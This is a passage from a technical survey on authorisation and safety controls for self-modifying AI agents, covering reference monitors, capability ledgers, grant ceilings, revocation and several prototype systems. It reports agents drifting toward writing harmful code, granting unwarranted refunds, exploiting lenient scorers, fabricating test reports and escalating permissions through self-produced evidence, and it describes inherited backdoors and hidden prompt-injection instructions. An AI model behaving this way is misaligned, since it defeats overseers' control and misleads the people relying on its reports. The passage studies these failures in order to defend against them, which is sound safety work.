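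Edits can also combine to create access that nobody approved. Suppose one update adds Bob to a group that may use any company bank account the agent knows of, when it knows of none. Another update then adds an account to the agent's memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for such pairs among updates produced by ordinary optimisation, with no attacker, and counted only pairs in which each update was safe and useful by itself. On banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, 22 of 157 pairs were unsafe in combination. On a much broader set of tasks, 19 of 1,243 were unsafe, so the rate depends strongly on how closely the updates are related. They also found unsafe combinations of three updates in which every pair was safe.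 Testing all combinations soon becomes impractical, because each new update can interact with everything the agent has kept.

### Misevolution in memory, tools and workflows

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "misevolution" for harmful changes that come from an agent's own improvement process and need no attacker. The researchers looked for it in several parts of an agent.

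In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and kept notes on the bug-fixing strategies that had helped. Its weights did not change. When asked for harmful code, the agent refused 99.4% of requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Memory can also change how an agent uses authority it already has. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent over 100 rounds. It behaved well until about round 60. Shortly before then, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings. Its permission to issue refunds never changed. Zhang and Zhang propose formal rules for grants of authority because of cases like this, in which an agent's behaviour changes but it keeps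 the authority given to an earlier version. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives a similar hypothetical example of an agent that has often done well by trusting a familiar colleague and gradually comes to treat familiarity as authorisation.

The experiment on tools used 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive file. The second was similar but had a security risk, such as an archive containing a file path that leads outside the intended folder. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, with a range of 56% to 76%. Some of these failures came from a faulty tool and others from careless use of a sound one. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details from customer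 data, then reused it on medical data. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can identify patients. This is much the same mistake as reusing the file server's saved permission, since the tool was adequate for the conditions it was written for. The 65.5% figure does not show how much of the risk comes from reuse, because it isn't a comparison with agents that write a fresh solution each time.

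For workflows, Shao and colleagues used an optimiser called AFlow to improve an agent that answered in a single step, over 20 rounds on programming exercises. The best version generated three answers, then chose among them in a further step. It refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%. The final step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which is rarely a refusal.

This could account for nearly all of the fall. If each of the three attempts has an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step picks a refusal only when all three attempts are refusals, then the workflow refuses in 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of cases. The refusal rate could therefore fall this far without the model becoming any more willing to help with harmful requests. Nothing in the new workflow looks dangerous, so a reviewer might well approve the edit.

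These experiments mostly measure what a model is willing to do, not what the surrounding system would permit. The results are worrying where a model's reluctance is the only safeguard. Reminding the coding agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decision raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below 99.4%. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether any loop can preserve a safety property over repeated cycles without human input.

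### Inherited contamination

In the cases so far, someone who read the right version of the code or notes could in principle have found the fault. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a fault that even such a reader would miss. It involved compilers, the programs that translate source code written by people into the binary code that a computer runs. The C compiler was itself written in C, so each version of the compiler translated the source of the next.

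He began with a harmless case. Suppose programmers want the compiler to recognise "\v" as the vertical tab, character number 11. They write 11 into the compiler's source, compile it and install the result. They can then replace the 11 in the source with "\v", because the installed compiler already translates "\v" to 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler inherits it.

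Thompson then showed how a back door could be inherited in the same way. He altered the compiler so that, when it translated the program that checks passwords, it added a second password known to him. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added another alteration that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes into the new version. After compiling once, he could delete both changes from the source, and every compiler built from the clean source would still contain the back door.

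Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. David A. Wheeler later described a countermeasure in his PhD dissertation. A tester builds the compiler from the same source with a second, independent compiler and compares the final results. This works because the second compiler does not share the suspect compiler's history.

In a self-modifying agent, the improver produces the next version, as a compiler would. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that tampered benchmarks can contaminate later versions of such an agent. The contamination often persisted through further evolution on clean benchmarks, though not every attempt worked.

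The comparison with Thompson's compiler is inexact because his back door copied itself perfectly, whereas a language model may drop or rewrite an inherited instruction at any edit. When only the harness changes, a harmful instruction also has to be in the stored text or code, where a careful reader could find it much more easily than contamination in a model's weights.

The choice of what to repair also depends on whether the editor is sound. Going back to the founder worked well against outdated permission checks because the founder was correct and the editor was sound. A contaminated editor may put the fault back into clean code, as Thompson's compiler did.

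## How do systems with a fixed boundary separate proposals, facts and authority?

An agent that can reintroduce a fault into clean code can also remove a permission check. A check that has to last must therefore sit behind a fixed boundary, where the agent can't edit it. In this arrangement, which is much older than language models, the agent can still propose any action, but the action takes effect only if the code behind the boundary accepts it.

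### Reference monitors, least privilege and capabilities

In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource, such as a file. It must also resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. The permission check in the file server described earlier would qualify only if all code had to go through it to delete a file and the improver could not edit the check.

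In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed principles for protecting information in computers. One was complete mediation, which requires a check on every access. They advised caution about reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. The optimised server that kept deleting files for Tom made this mistake. Another principle, least privilege, is that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. An assistant that answers questions about suppliers needs permission to read the supplier list but not to edit it.

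A capability is a reference to a resource that also carries permission to use it and that a program cannot forge. In this technical sense, the word means authority, not skill. A program with a capability for reading the supplier list cannot use that capability to edit the list or read the payroll.

Capabilities suit agents because language models are easy to mislead. A web page may contain a hidden instruction to delete a file, and an agent that reads the page may try to follow it. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system from Amazon designed on the assumption that such attacks succeed. The hidden text can change what the agent requests, but it cannot supply a capability the agent lacks. It can still lead the agent to misuse the capabilities it has, so it is safer to give the agent few of them.

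### One change to a shared file

Suppose a colleague asks the office assistant to correct a phone number in a shared list of suppliers. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a prototype runtime, the software an agent runs inside, that would handle this change in stages.

The model writes a request to replace one line of the file. This is only a proposal. The runtime accepts it under this rule:

accept = active ∧ capability ∧ task limit ∧ approval ∧ budget ∧ built-in operation

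The symbol ∧ means "and", so every condition must hold. The agent must still be active and must have a capability for changing this file. The change must fall within the limits of the current task, which may be narrower than the agent's capabilities. A fixed policy or a person must approve the change, but approval does not make up for a missing capability. The agent must also have enough budget left, and the change must go through one of the runtime's own operations for writing files.

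A separate check covers the information in the request. The runtime labels data by sensitivity, and anything the agent writes takes the strictest label among the data it is working from. If the assistant has the payroll in its working text, the runtime may block it from correcting a phone number in the supplier list, even though the number has nothing to do with salaries. In some cases a person can approve that one write without relaxing the rule.

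An accepted change then goes through these steps:

1. The runtime records what it is about to do and reserves any limited-use permission that the change requires.
2. Immediately before writing, it checks the permission and the destination again.
3. It writes the new line.
4. It records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown, with links to the request and the permission.
5. It charges the work to the agent's budget.

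If the list is in a Git repository, the assistant must also send a code it received when it last read the repository. The code depends on the repository's contents. If a colleague has edited the list since then, the code no longer matches, and the runtime rejects the change instead of overwriting the colleague's work.

A crash between steps 3 and 4 would leave a record of what the runtime intended to do but not of what happened. After restarting, the runtime marks the outcome as unknown and does not repeat the write. Correcting a phone number twice would be harmless, but repeating a payment could pay a supplier twice. Some services can supply a receipt that shows whether the write went through. Otherwise a person has to investigate.

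### Claims, records and permissions

After the file changes, the assistant writes, "I've updated the supplier list." This is a claim by the language model, and such claims can be false, as the invented test report in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment showed. The runtime's record is better evidence because it comes from the code that wrote the file.

A true claim can also refer to the wrong work. For example, a reviewer may have approved a patch with the right filename, but from an earlier attempt. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets only one program change the official status of a coding task. That program accepts a report that work is "tested" or "reviewed" only if the report matches the current task and the exact patch.

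Even a truthful report may be incomplete. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the example of an agent that has approval to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The database reports success, but a trigger, a rule that runs automatically after certain changes, has also added a notification that nobody approved. Rereading the invoice would confirm its new status and miss the notification. Their system, EffectMatch, makes the update provisionally and compares what changed with what the application approved:

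approved = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

actual = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification}

The approved and actual sets differ, so EffectMatch undoes both changes before they become permanent. The application supplies the approved set and a database monitor supplies the actual one, so the check doesn't rely on the agent's own account. On twelve business tasks, EffectMatch accepted every correct run and rejected all 39 task-fault combinations its developers tried. It can do this only where it can observe or block every way the data might change.

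Agent libOS never accepts a record of past events as permission to act, even if the record is complete and accurate. If Priya allowed an edit on Monday, she may have meant only that one. Records can still reduce what an agent may do, by showing that it has used up its budget or a one-use permission.

### Work that began under old rules

Agents may work for hours on a proposal, and the rules can change before they finish. Suppose that at nine the assistant starts preparing a large order from the company's list of approved suppliers. At ten someone removes a supplier from the list, and at eleven the assistant submits the order.

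In *Authority at Commit Time*, Salas (2026) proposes that agents submit such actions as proposals to a central service, which alone can carry them out. Each proposal lists the rules and facts it depends on, with their versions, and the model, prompts, tools and verifier used in the work. The service compares these with the current versions. If anything relevant to the task has changed, the service rejects the proposal and the agent starts again from the current state, even if the new order might be the same. A change to the company's holiday policy would not affect the order, so the work could continue.

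Databases have long used this method, called optimistic concurrency control, to let many users work at once and retry when their changes conflict. Salas's main addition is to treat permissions and the agent's own components as things that can go out of date. The same rule would catch the stale program-search scores described earlier.

A proposal based on current rules must still pass the current verifier. If it does, the service reserves a unique identifier for the action, such as an order, before sending it. If the network then fails and the agent submits the order again, the service returns its earlier decision instead of placing a second order. The rules can change in the short gap between acceptance and the order taking effect, and such a change does not automatically cancel the order. When the service is unavailable, agents may keep working, but nothing they propose takes effect.

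The comparison covers only the dependencies that a proposal lists, so someone outside the agent has to decide which dependencies each task requires. One of Salas's tests checks that the service rejects a proposal that leaves out a required fact.

Salas tested a local prototype by replaying proposals that a language model had written earlier. When every action had to go through the service, the service issued 18 commands and 18 effects followed. In other runs, agents also had passwords that let them bypass the service, and this produced eight more effects. Comparing the outside system's log with the service's records revealed all eight, but only after they had happened, and the comparison depended on the outside log being complete.

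### Agent libOS and new tools

An agent in Agent libOS can install new skills, write its own tools, create child agents and save its state. None of these gives it more access to existing files or services. A skill may contain instructions for publishing code, for example, but the agent still needs a separate permission to publish. Any tool the agent writes can reach the outside world only through the runtime, which applies the same checks as before.

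The operator can switch on a machine-learning classifier that looks for suspicious requests. The classifier can send a request to a person or prevent automatic approval, but it cannot grant a missing permission, so wrongly judging an action safe would not authorise it.

In Zhang's main tests, scripts carried out 33 tasks, some of which tried to gain access through new skills, generated tools or child agents. With the full runtime, all 33 tasks succeeded, none of the 119 recorded effects was unauthorised, and the runtime blocked nothing it should have allowed. With a simple wrapper that ran whichever tool the script called, 20 of 29 effects were unauthorised. With a wrapper that asked for confirmation first, 20 of 64 effects were still unauthorised.

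Zhang made these alternatives deliberately simple, so the comparison overstates the full runtime's advantage. The tests that removed parts of the runtime are more informative. Two unauthorised effects occurred without the separation between different agents' memories, and one occurred without the limit on what child agents inherit. Without the approval step, one task failed but no unauthorised effects occurred, so these tests show little about how much safety that step adds.

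A live model also completed 12 longer runs, all safely. In three of them, it had to issue a partial refund through a simulated customer website while ignoring a malicious instruction on the site. The scripted tests measure the runtime, not an agent's judgement, and the live runs used only one model configuration.

Agent libOS mediates only the operations that pass through it. If the operator also lets the agent run an ordinary program, such as a Python interpreter, that program can change any file that the user's account can change.

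### L3M's ledger of grants

L3M stores its agents' permissions in a ledger that lists every agent with its parent and the grants it has received. Entries can be added, but nobody can alter old ones. A person writes the original grant. An agent can create child agents and give them permissions, but L3M checks each request against the ledger and refuses any that exceeds the parent's own grant. No agent can give itself permissions.

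This ledger is also a record, but its entries do confer authority, because only L3M's own code writes them, after checking that whoever issued the grant was entitled to issue it. The sentence "Priya says I may edit this" in an agent's notes confers no authority, because the agent could have written it. Eisenach and colleagues give the example of an instruction file in a repository that contains a claim that agents may publish to the main branch. An agent may believe the claim and try to publish, but the attempt fails.

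When an agent starts, L3M creates a capability, called a token, for each permission in the agent's grant. Every operation on files, the network or other protected resources requires the matching token. If the agent lacks a token that a tool needs, that tool does not appear among the agent's tools.

The agent can extend itself by writing new tools. Suppose it often searches a project for comments marked "TODO". Instead of reading every file with the language model, it can write a short program that does the search, and then use the model once to interpret the results. Before L3M offers the program as a tool, it makes three checks:

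- The source code must not contain unsafe features, such as a way to create tokens.
- The program must declare each kind of access it uses. If it fetches a web page without declaring network access, it does not compile.
- The agent must already have tokens for everything the program declares.

As with proof-carrying code, L3M can accept a program without trusting whoever wrote it. The agent gains a faster way to use the permissions it already has, but no new permissions.

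L3M is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Eisenach and colleagues have proved properties of the code that runs, including that a child's grant never exceeds its parent's when the parent creates the child. These proofs cover individual checks but not a whole session. L3M also depends on unproved parts, such as the Linux kernel and the code that connects tools to the operating system.

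Eisenach and colleagues tested how much work agents can do under such limits on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, with three attempts at each. Every setup used Claude Opus 5. The restricted agents had no general command line, only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance.

| Setup | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, all permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a command line | 41.7% |
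| L3M, restricted tools | 27.0% |
| L3M, restricted tools, none written by the agent | 24.3% |

The restricted agents solved about two thirds as many tasks as the agents with a command line. Over repeated attempts, they succeeded 18 times, compared with 34 for the agents with a command line. The last two rows differ by 2.7 points, which is a single task, so it is unclear whether letting agents write their own tools helps. Eisenach and colleagues attribute L3M's lower score than Claude Code to a lack of tuning. Claude Code could also reach the internet from its command line, which L3M's sandbox prevents.

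They also describe how an agent inside L3M could improve others by reading its child agents' logs, comparing different instructions, and proposing a better version. Only a person could publish the new instructions for other agents to use. They have not measured any improvement from this process.

### OurArk's human custodian

L3M lets an agent adopt a new tool as soon as it passes the checks. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Code Is the Body*, instead require a person to accept every lasting change. Their system, OurArk, is for personal agents that develop over many years. They describe an agent as

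A = (B, S, R)

The body, B, is a versioned repository that contains the agent's code, prompts, tools, policies and tests. The private state, S, includes the agent's memories, logs and passwords. R is an outside language model, which the owner can replace without changing the agent's identity. A human custodian holds the body and private state and decides which changes to accept.

The main example is an agent called Enoch. A change may start with a request from the user, a lesson from earlier work, or an idea from another agent. Enoch edits a separate copy of its body, runs the tests and submits the result for review. The original changes only when the custodian merges the edit. If the updated agent then fails its health checks, the system restores the previous version.

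OurArk can also create a new agent from an existing body. The new agent gets its own name, purpose and history, and must pass the tests it inherits before it can start. It does not receive its parent's memories or passwords. Zhao and Zhao have produced one lineage this way, from Lucy to Adam to Seth to Enoch.

The policies and tests belong to the body, so an agent can propose weakening both. An edit could remove a permission check and the test that would have caught the removal. The custodian's review is then the main protection, and it works only if the custodian notices the change. Zhao and Zhao say the program that makes the edits has wider access to files than it should have in real use. The records of tasks and ancestry also offer no reliable way to detect tampering. OurArk separates proposals from accepted changes fairly clearly but protects its facts less well.

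All 29 tests of the program that creates new agents passed, as did all 753 tests of Enoch. Most of these tests used stand-ins for outside services, and none used a live language model. They show that the parts work together as intended, but not whether agents improve over time or whether a custodian can keep up with the reviews.

### The Infinity Machine's private grading

The Infinity Machine lets a program accept most changes, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but protects more of the process. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with a fixed kernel and an editable "genome". The genome contains prompts, tools, skills, notes on what has worked, and the procedure for improving all of these. The kernel contains the scoring programs, the archive, the budget and the rules for accepting changes. It also records which tools agents use, so it does not have to rely on the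 agents' own reports.

When the system works on a research problem, its agents see a public score. On tasks with hidden data, a private score on that data determines which results count. For instance, an agent designing a route-planning program can test it on some maps, while the kernel grades it on others. Problems with an exact answer may have no data to hide, in which case the private score comes from running the same checker again.

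Changes to the genome must pass a stricter test. An edit can change at most 12 files, all in the genome. The edited version's score must not fall by more than 0.03 on either the development tasks or a separate hidden set, and it must cost at most 1.5 times as much as the current version. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the system waits for a person to review the edit, because such a large gain may indicate reward hacking.

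Suppose the current version scores 0.50 on the development tasks and 0.48 on the hidden ones, and costs $2.00. An edited version scores 0.56 and 0.46, and costs $2.80. The kernel can accept the edit because the hidden score fell by only 0.02 and the cost rose by a factor of 1.4. It would reject the edit if the cost were $3.20. Small losses may still accumulate if each accepted version becomes the standard for the next. Ten edits that each lost 0.02 would lower the hidden score by 0.20, though each edit would pass the test.

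There is almost no evidence of how this works in practice, because the system tried only once to adopt a set of notes it had written for itself, and the kernel rejected them on cost. The research results are more substantial. Ganesan reports four results in quantum information that improve on the published records, including a 44-gate circuit with a depth of 6, where the best previous 44-gate circuit had a depth of 8. He chose the problems himself, wrote their checking programs, and passed lessons from one session to the next. He says his own changes to the system were decisive for several results.

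Agents could not edit the scoring programs, but four times they exploited lenient ones, usually within one round, by finding solutions that scored well for the wrong reasons. In one case, the program counted the parameters of a small neural network.

In another mode, an agent chooses the problem and writes the scoring program, and other agents and the kernel check it. These checks prevented one false discovery, when an auditing agent found that the supposed record of 215 was out of date and the real one was 223. They missed a more basic mistake in a later run. The task was to sort 31 numbers with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent had entered the scoring range the wrong way round, so the actual rule was:

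score = (comparisons − 175) / 11

A poor solution with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The search found no valid solution with 179, so the scoring mistake did not affect the result. If the search had found one, the system would have treated it as worse than the record and probably not reported it. The fixed boundary that kept the agents from tampering with the score would also have kept them from correcting it.

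### How the systems compare

| System | What may change | Who or what scores | Who or what promotes | Where the facts are | Who can widen permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent libOS | Skills, tools, child agents | No built-in score | The agent, within the runtime's checks | Runtime's database | The operator |
| L3M | Tools, each agent's own instructions | No built-in score | Fixed checks for tools; a person for shared instructions | Protected logs and ledger | A person, or a higher agent within its own limits |
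| OurArk | The whole body, including policies and tests | The body's tests and a reviewer | The human custodian | Git history and ordinary logs | The custodian |
| Infinity Machine | Prompts, tools, skills, notes, improvement procedure | The kernel | The kernel; a person for very large gains | The kernel's archive | The operator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | A fixed benchmark | A fixed archive rule | The archive, plus logs from the agent's own code | The developers |
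| AlphaEvolve | Marked code and advice in prompts | The user's evaluator | Fixed database rules; people decide what to use | The program database | The user and the developers |

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve also have fixed parts, but these mainly protect the scoring and the search. A candidate gets whatever access its test environment allows. In Agent libOS and L3M, the fixed part controls what each agent may do, and neither system evaluates whether a new version is better than the old one.

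Each system's developers ran the evaluations themselves, mostly on prototypes. L3M's comparison is the easiest to repeat because it uses a public benchmark and its code is public. Others can also check the Infinity Machine's quantum results, since Ganesan has published the data and code. Neither check would show that the permission controls can withstand a determined attacker.

The Infinity Machine and SEVerA, which requires proofs, both combine program search with a fixed boundary. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search could also run inside a system such as Agent libOS. The agent would still rewrite its code and keep an archive of versions, but each version's actions would have to pass the runtime's checks. The evaluator, the archive and the grants would be outside the code the agent could edit.

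In a system with a fixed boundary, developers should test each version with the permissions it will have in use. Otherwise the search may favour an agent that solves problems by opening files it will not be allowed to open later. A high score could make a version eligible to replace the current one without changing either version's permissions. But the permissions would still be granted to a particular agent, so someone would have to decide whether a version with different code counts as that agent.

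## Can a permission pass to a changed, copied or restored agent?

Suppose the office assistant received permission to order supplies and has since rewritten its instructions, added a tool and switched to a different language model. Zhang and Zhang ask when a permission should survive such changes. They treat the model and its harness together as the agent that holds the permission. They also consider two factors outside the agent, the stage its task has reached and the state of the controls around it.

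### The ceiling and the envelope

In their design, a monitor outside the agent's control stores the grant and checks every action that has a protected effect, such as spending money or changing a shared file. A grant sets three things:

- The effect ceiling, B, is the set of all the effects the agent could ever cause under this grant. Only the user can change it, by issuing a new grant.
- The active authority, P, is the set of effects the agent may cause at the moment. It has a starting value and can then grow or shrink.
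- The transition envelope lists the kinds of change that the grant may survive, such as new notes in the agent's memory.

Suppose the assistant's ceiling covers reading the supplier list, editing it and ordering from one shop, and that it starts with permission only to read. It can give up authority at any time. To gain some, it must meet a condition in the grant, for example that a colleague has accepted ten of its suggested edits. The monitor then applies what Zhang and Zhang call a clamp:

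P = proposed P ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means the items that are in both sets. If the assistant meets the condition and proposes reading, editing and paying invoices, the monitor activates reading and editing. It cannot activate paying invoices, whatever the evidence, because that permission is outside B.

### Why no effect can exceed the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang prove that, under certain conditions, no change to an agent can lead to a protected effect outside the ceiling. They call this non-amplification. For an action a by an agent in state S, let Req(a) be the effects the monitor has verified that the action requests, and Eff(S, a) the effects it really has. The proof is a chain of three inclusions, where X ⊆ Y means that everything in X is also in Y:

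Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

Suppose the assistant corrects a phone number in the supplier list.

1. Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a): the correction does nothing beyond what the monitor expects, such as also emailing the list to someone. The theorem assumes this, so the people who build the monitor and the tools have to make it true.
2. Req(a) ⊆ P: the monitor compares the request with the active authority and rejects the action if anything is missing. The theorem assumes that the agent cannot alter the monitor.
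3. P ⊆ B: the clamp ensures this. If the assistant hands part of the job to another agent, the theorem also requires that agent's authority to stay within the assistant's own.

So the action's real effects are all in B. Under complete mediation, every protected effect must pass through the monitor, so the same reasoning covers all of them. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so the result would hold even if a program search rewrote the whole agent, as long as the conditions still held.

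The first inclusion is the hardest to guarantee. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that may edit files and run tests but may not use the network. Its harness loads a new network service without notifying the monitor. The agent then configures the test runner to send its output to an outside server. The monitor receives only a request to run local tests, so it approves it. Each further run sends out more data, so the number of violations can grow without limit even though the monitor applies its rule correctly every time.

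A monitor also can't determine exactly what an agent could do by combining its permitted actions, because some of those actions run arbitrary programs. It has to overestimate, so it will sometimes block an agent that would have done nothing wrong.

The theorem also covers effects only one at a time. An agent permitted to read salary data and send messages could leak someone's salary through two permitted effects. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limits on the combined effects of separate actions as one of the field's two main unresolved gaps.

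### How a grant can lapse below the ceiling

An agent can stay within its ceiling and still no longer be the agent the user approved. Suppose the assistant's operator switches to another company's model, but the assistant keeps the same tools and requests the same effects. If the envelope does not allow a change of provider, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, and the user decides whether to issue a new one.

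The monitor checks the envelope separately from the ceiling:

| | Proposed authority within the ceiling | Proposed authority above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Change allowed by the envelope | The grant continues | The grant continues, cut back to the ceiling |
| Change not allowed by the envelope | The monitor suspends the grant | The monitor suspends the grant |

The bottom left cell shows the biggest difference between this design and an ordinary spending limit or list of permitted actions, which would let the assistant continue.

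A change in the task can matter even if no code has changed. When a coding agent moves from testing its work to pushing it to a shared repository, its model, harness and list of tools may be exactly the same, but its next action will affect other people. A user who allowed the agent to edit and test might not have meant to allow pushing. Zhang and Zhang therefore make a grant depend partly on the phase of the task. A system that reconsiders permissions only when the agent's tools change would miss a change of phase. One that cancels the grant whenever any byte of the agent changes would catch every change to the agent, but would also reject many harmless ones.

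The envelope is awkward to write for program search because a search may edit the agent's code hundreds of times. If the envelope excludes code edits, the user has to renew the grant after every accepted edit. If it includes them, the user has to rely almost entirely on the ceiling for protection from bad edits.

Changes that the envelope allows individually can also cause problems in combination. One permitted edit might add a software package and another might change a setting, and together they open a network connection. The pairs of harmless updates described earlier had the same problem. Zhang and Zhang call it the main open problem in their model. They suggest that before each action the monitor should estimate what the agent can now do, instead of relying on the envelope alone.

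Permissions may also need to shrink when neither the agent nor its task has changed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent that passed its evaluation in calm markets. A severe disruption makes that evaluation irrelevant, so the system might lower the agent's trading limit or require a person to approve each trade. The system also numbers each version of the agent's authority so that it can catch orders already under way. If it approves an order under version 41 and the limit falls before the order goes out, the version becomes 42 and the order needs fresh approval. Salas's commit service, described earlier, also compares versions, but in Shajari's system the version can change without anyone editing a rule. Shajari tested the design only with scripted scenarios in simulated trading.

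### Evidence that the agent can produce itself

Many proposals for governing agents would give an agent more freedom as it builds a good record. Suppose an agent can spend up to £50 per purchase at first, and the limit rises to a maximum of £200 after twenty purchases without a complaint. A hidden instruction on a web page could mislead the agent into making twenty small purchases, such as boxes of paper clips, and then spending £200. Even on the first day, then, the worst that could happen is a £200 purchase.

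Zhang and Zhang prove a general version of this. If an agent can use authority it already has to produce all the evidence it needs, their analysis cannot guarantee anything tighter than B. The agent may produce that evidence in stages. For example, permission to run tests lets it collect passing results, which might earn it permission to install software on a trial server, and a clean record there might earn it access to the real server.

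A tighter guarantee must depend on something the agent cannot bring about, such as an outside audit, a manager's signature or the passage of time. If every route to the £200 limit requires Priya's signature, the guarantee stays at £50 until she signs. Every route must require it because the agent could use any that she had overlooked.

Evidence from the agent can still be useful. Gradual increases limit the damage from ordinary mistakes by a new agent and reduce how often it has to ask for approval. The evidence can be fairly weak, because nothing the agent does can raise B. An agent that fools the evidence check can raise P only as far as B, which the user has already accepted. Schemes that remove the last limit once an agent has proved itself lose this protection. If the agent can earn every promotion by its own conduct, such a scheme guarantees only what its highest level guarantees.

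An agent's active authority also tends to rise and stay high, because evidence accumulates and nothing forces the agent to give up permissions. Zhang and Zhang suggest dropping permissions the agent has not used for a while. This reduces the authority in force at a typical moment, but it doesn't improve the guarantee, since the agent can earn the permissions back the same way it first earned them.

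The user still has to choose the ceiling B, and Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for doing so. Setting it high makes the theorem nearly useless, while setting it low repeatedly interrupts useful work. They have not built or measured anything, so it is unclear how often grants go out of date in the ways they describe, or how often users would have to renew them.

### Two children with one budget

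The model for a single agent requires a child's budget to be no larger than its parent's, but does not limit the combined budget of siblings. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and run as one live process. It produces two new versions, both harmless, and each passes review and inherits the parent's permission. Neither child can spend more than 100 units, but together they can spend 200 and run as two processes. If every agent were replaced by two children on the same terms, ten rounds would produce 1,024 agents that could together spend 102,400 units, even though each approval would look correct on its own.

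Permissions can also combine across branches. One child might keep permission to read confidential data while its sibling keeps permission to send files outside the company. If a later version merged their code and received both permissions, it could send confidential data outside the company, which nobody had approved.

Zhu and Wang's solution is a ledger outside the agents' control, which covers the whole population descended from one grant. It records what each agent has spent, and divides only what is left. At all times:

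total spent so far + total left to all active agents ≤ original grant

Suppose the parent has spent 25 of its 100 units when it forks, meaning that several agents replace it. The ledger can divide the remaining 75 units between the children, for example 45 and 30. If the first child then spends 20, the children have 25 and 30 left, and the 45 units spent plus the 55 remaining still total 100. The children can fork again, but their descendants will share those same 55 units.

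Permissions that are not amounts are harder to divide. In the prototype, only one active agent can hold a particular permission. If both children need to pay suppliers, the developers could define narrower permissions, such as permission to pay particular suppliers, and give each child different ones. Each permission describes a complete effect, which can include the operation, the data and the destination, to stop descendants from combining halves of permissions. An agent that combines two branches does not receive both branches' permissions, because the protocol has no rule for merging them. Someone outside would have to issue a new grant.

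The ledger also stores a limit on the total authority the population may hold at one time. The limit applies to new grants too, so a series of them cannot push the total above it.

### Replacement

Even replacing one agent with another can briefly double its authority. If a system first activates the new version and then shuts down the old one, a crash between the two steps leaves both able to spend. Reversing the order may leave neither running. Zhu and Wang's protocol makes the change in these stages:

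1. Someone proposes a new version, which has no authority yet.
2. A reviewer who does not answer to whoever proposed the change certifies it.
3. The ledger reserves what remains of the old version's authority for the new one. Until the change is complete or abandoned, it rejects any new spending by the old version.
4. In one indivisible step, the ledger deactivates the old version and activates the new one.

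In a fork, the ledger checks all the children together, then deactivates the parent and activates the children in one step. The parent cannot stay active because the same remaining budget would belong to both the parent and the children. If the parent's code is still useful, one of the children can run an identical copy.

The rule about reviewers prevents an agent from certifying its own successor, either directly or through reviewers it has created. Reviewing agents under the same control as the agent that proposed the change would not count as independent, however many there were. The ledger records that an independent reviewer approved the change, but not whether the reviewer was right.

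### Revocation

If a user withdraws permission from an agent, its descendants should lose it too, including any that are offline at the time. The ledger gives every agent a complete list of the ancestors its authority depends on, and keeps a permanent list of revoked ancestors. Before each protected action, the ledger checks whether the two lists overlap.

Suppose a user revokes an agent's grant while the agent's grandchild is running offline on a laptop. Nobody has to find the laptop, because when the grandchild reconnects and tries to make a payment, the ledger finds the revoked ancestor in its list and refuses the payment. The optimised file server that kept deleting files for Tom had no such check.

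An agent keeps its authority when its parent retires through ordinary replacement, because nobody has revoked the parent. Revoking a parent does not reverse payments that its descendants have already made.

The user may want to keep using code from a revoked line of agents, perhaps because the original grant was too broad but the software was sound. Under the protocol, someone independent of whoever proposed the new agent must issue a new grant after every agent in the old population is inactive. The new agent can run the same code, but it has no parent in the ledger and receives nothing from the old grant. Agents cannot remove the revoked ancestor from the list of ancestors, because they cannot write to the ledger.

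### Rollback

Restoring an earlier version is a standard way to recover from a bad update, but a saved copy of an agent may include approvals and a budget that the agent has since used. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, warns that restoring an agent can revive authority it has already used up. Only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed provide any means of rollback. In a very small test, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (*ACRFence*, 2026) found that restored agents could reuse single-use approvals only when the server kept no record of their use.

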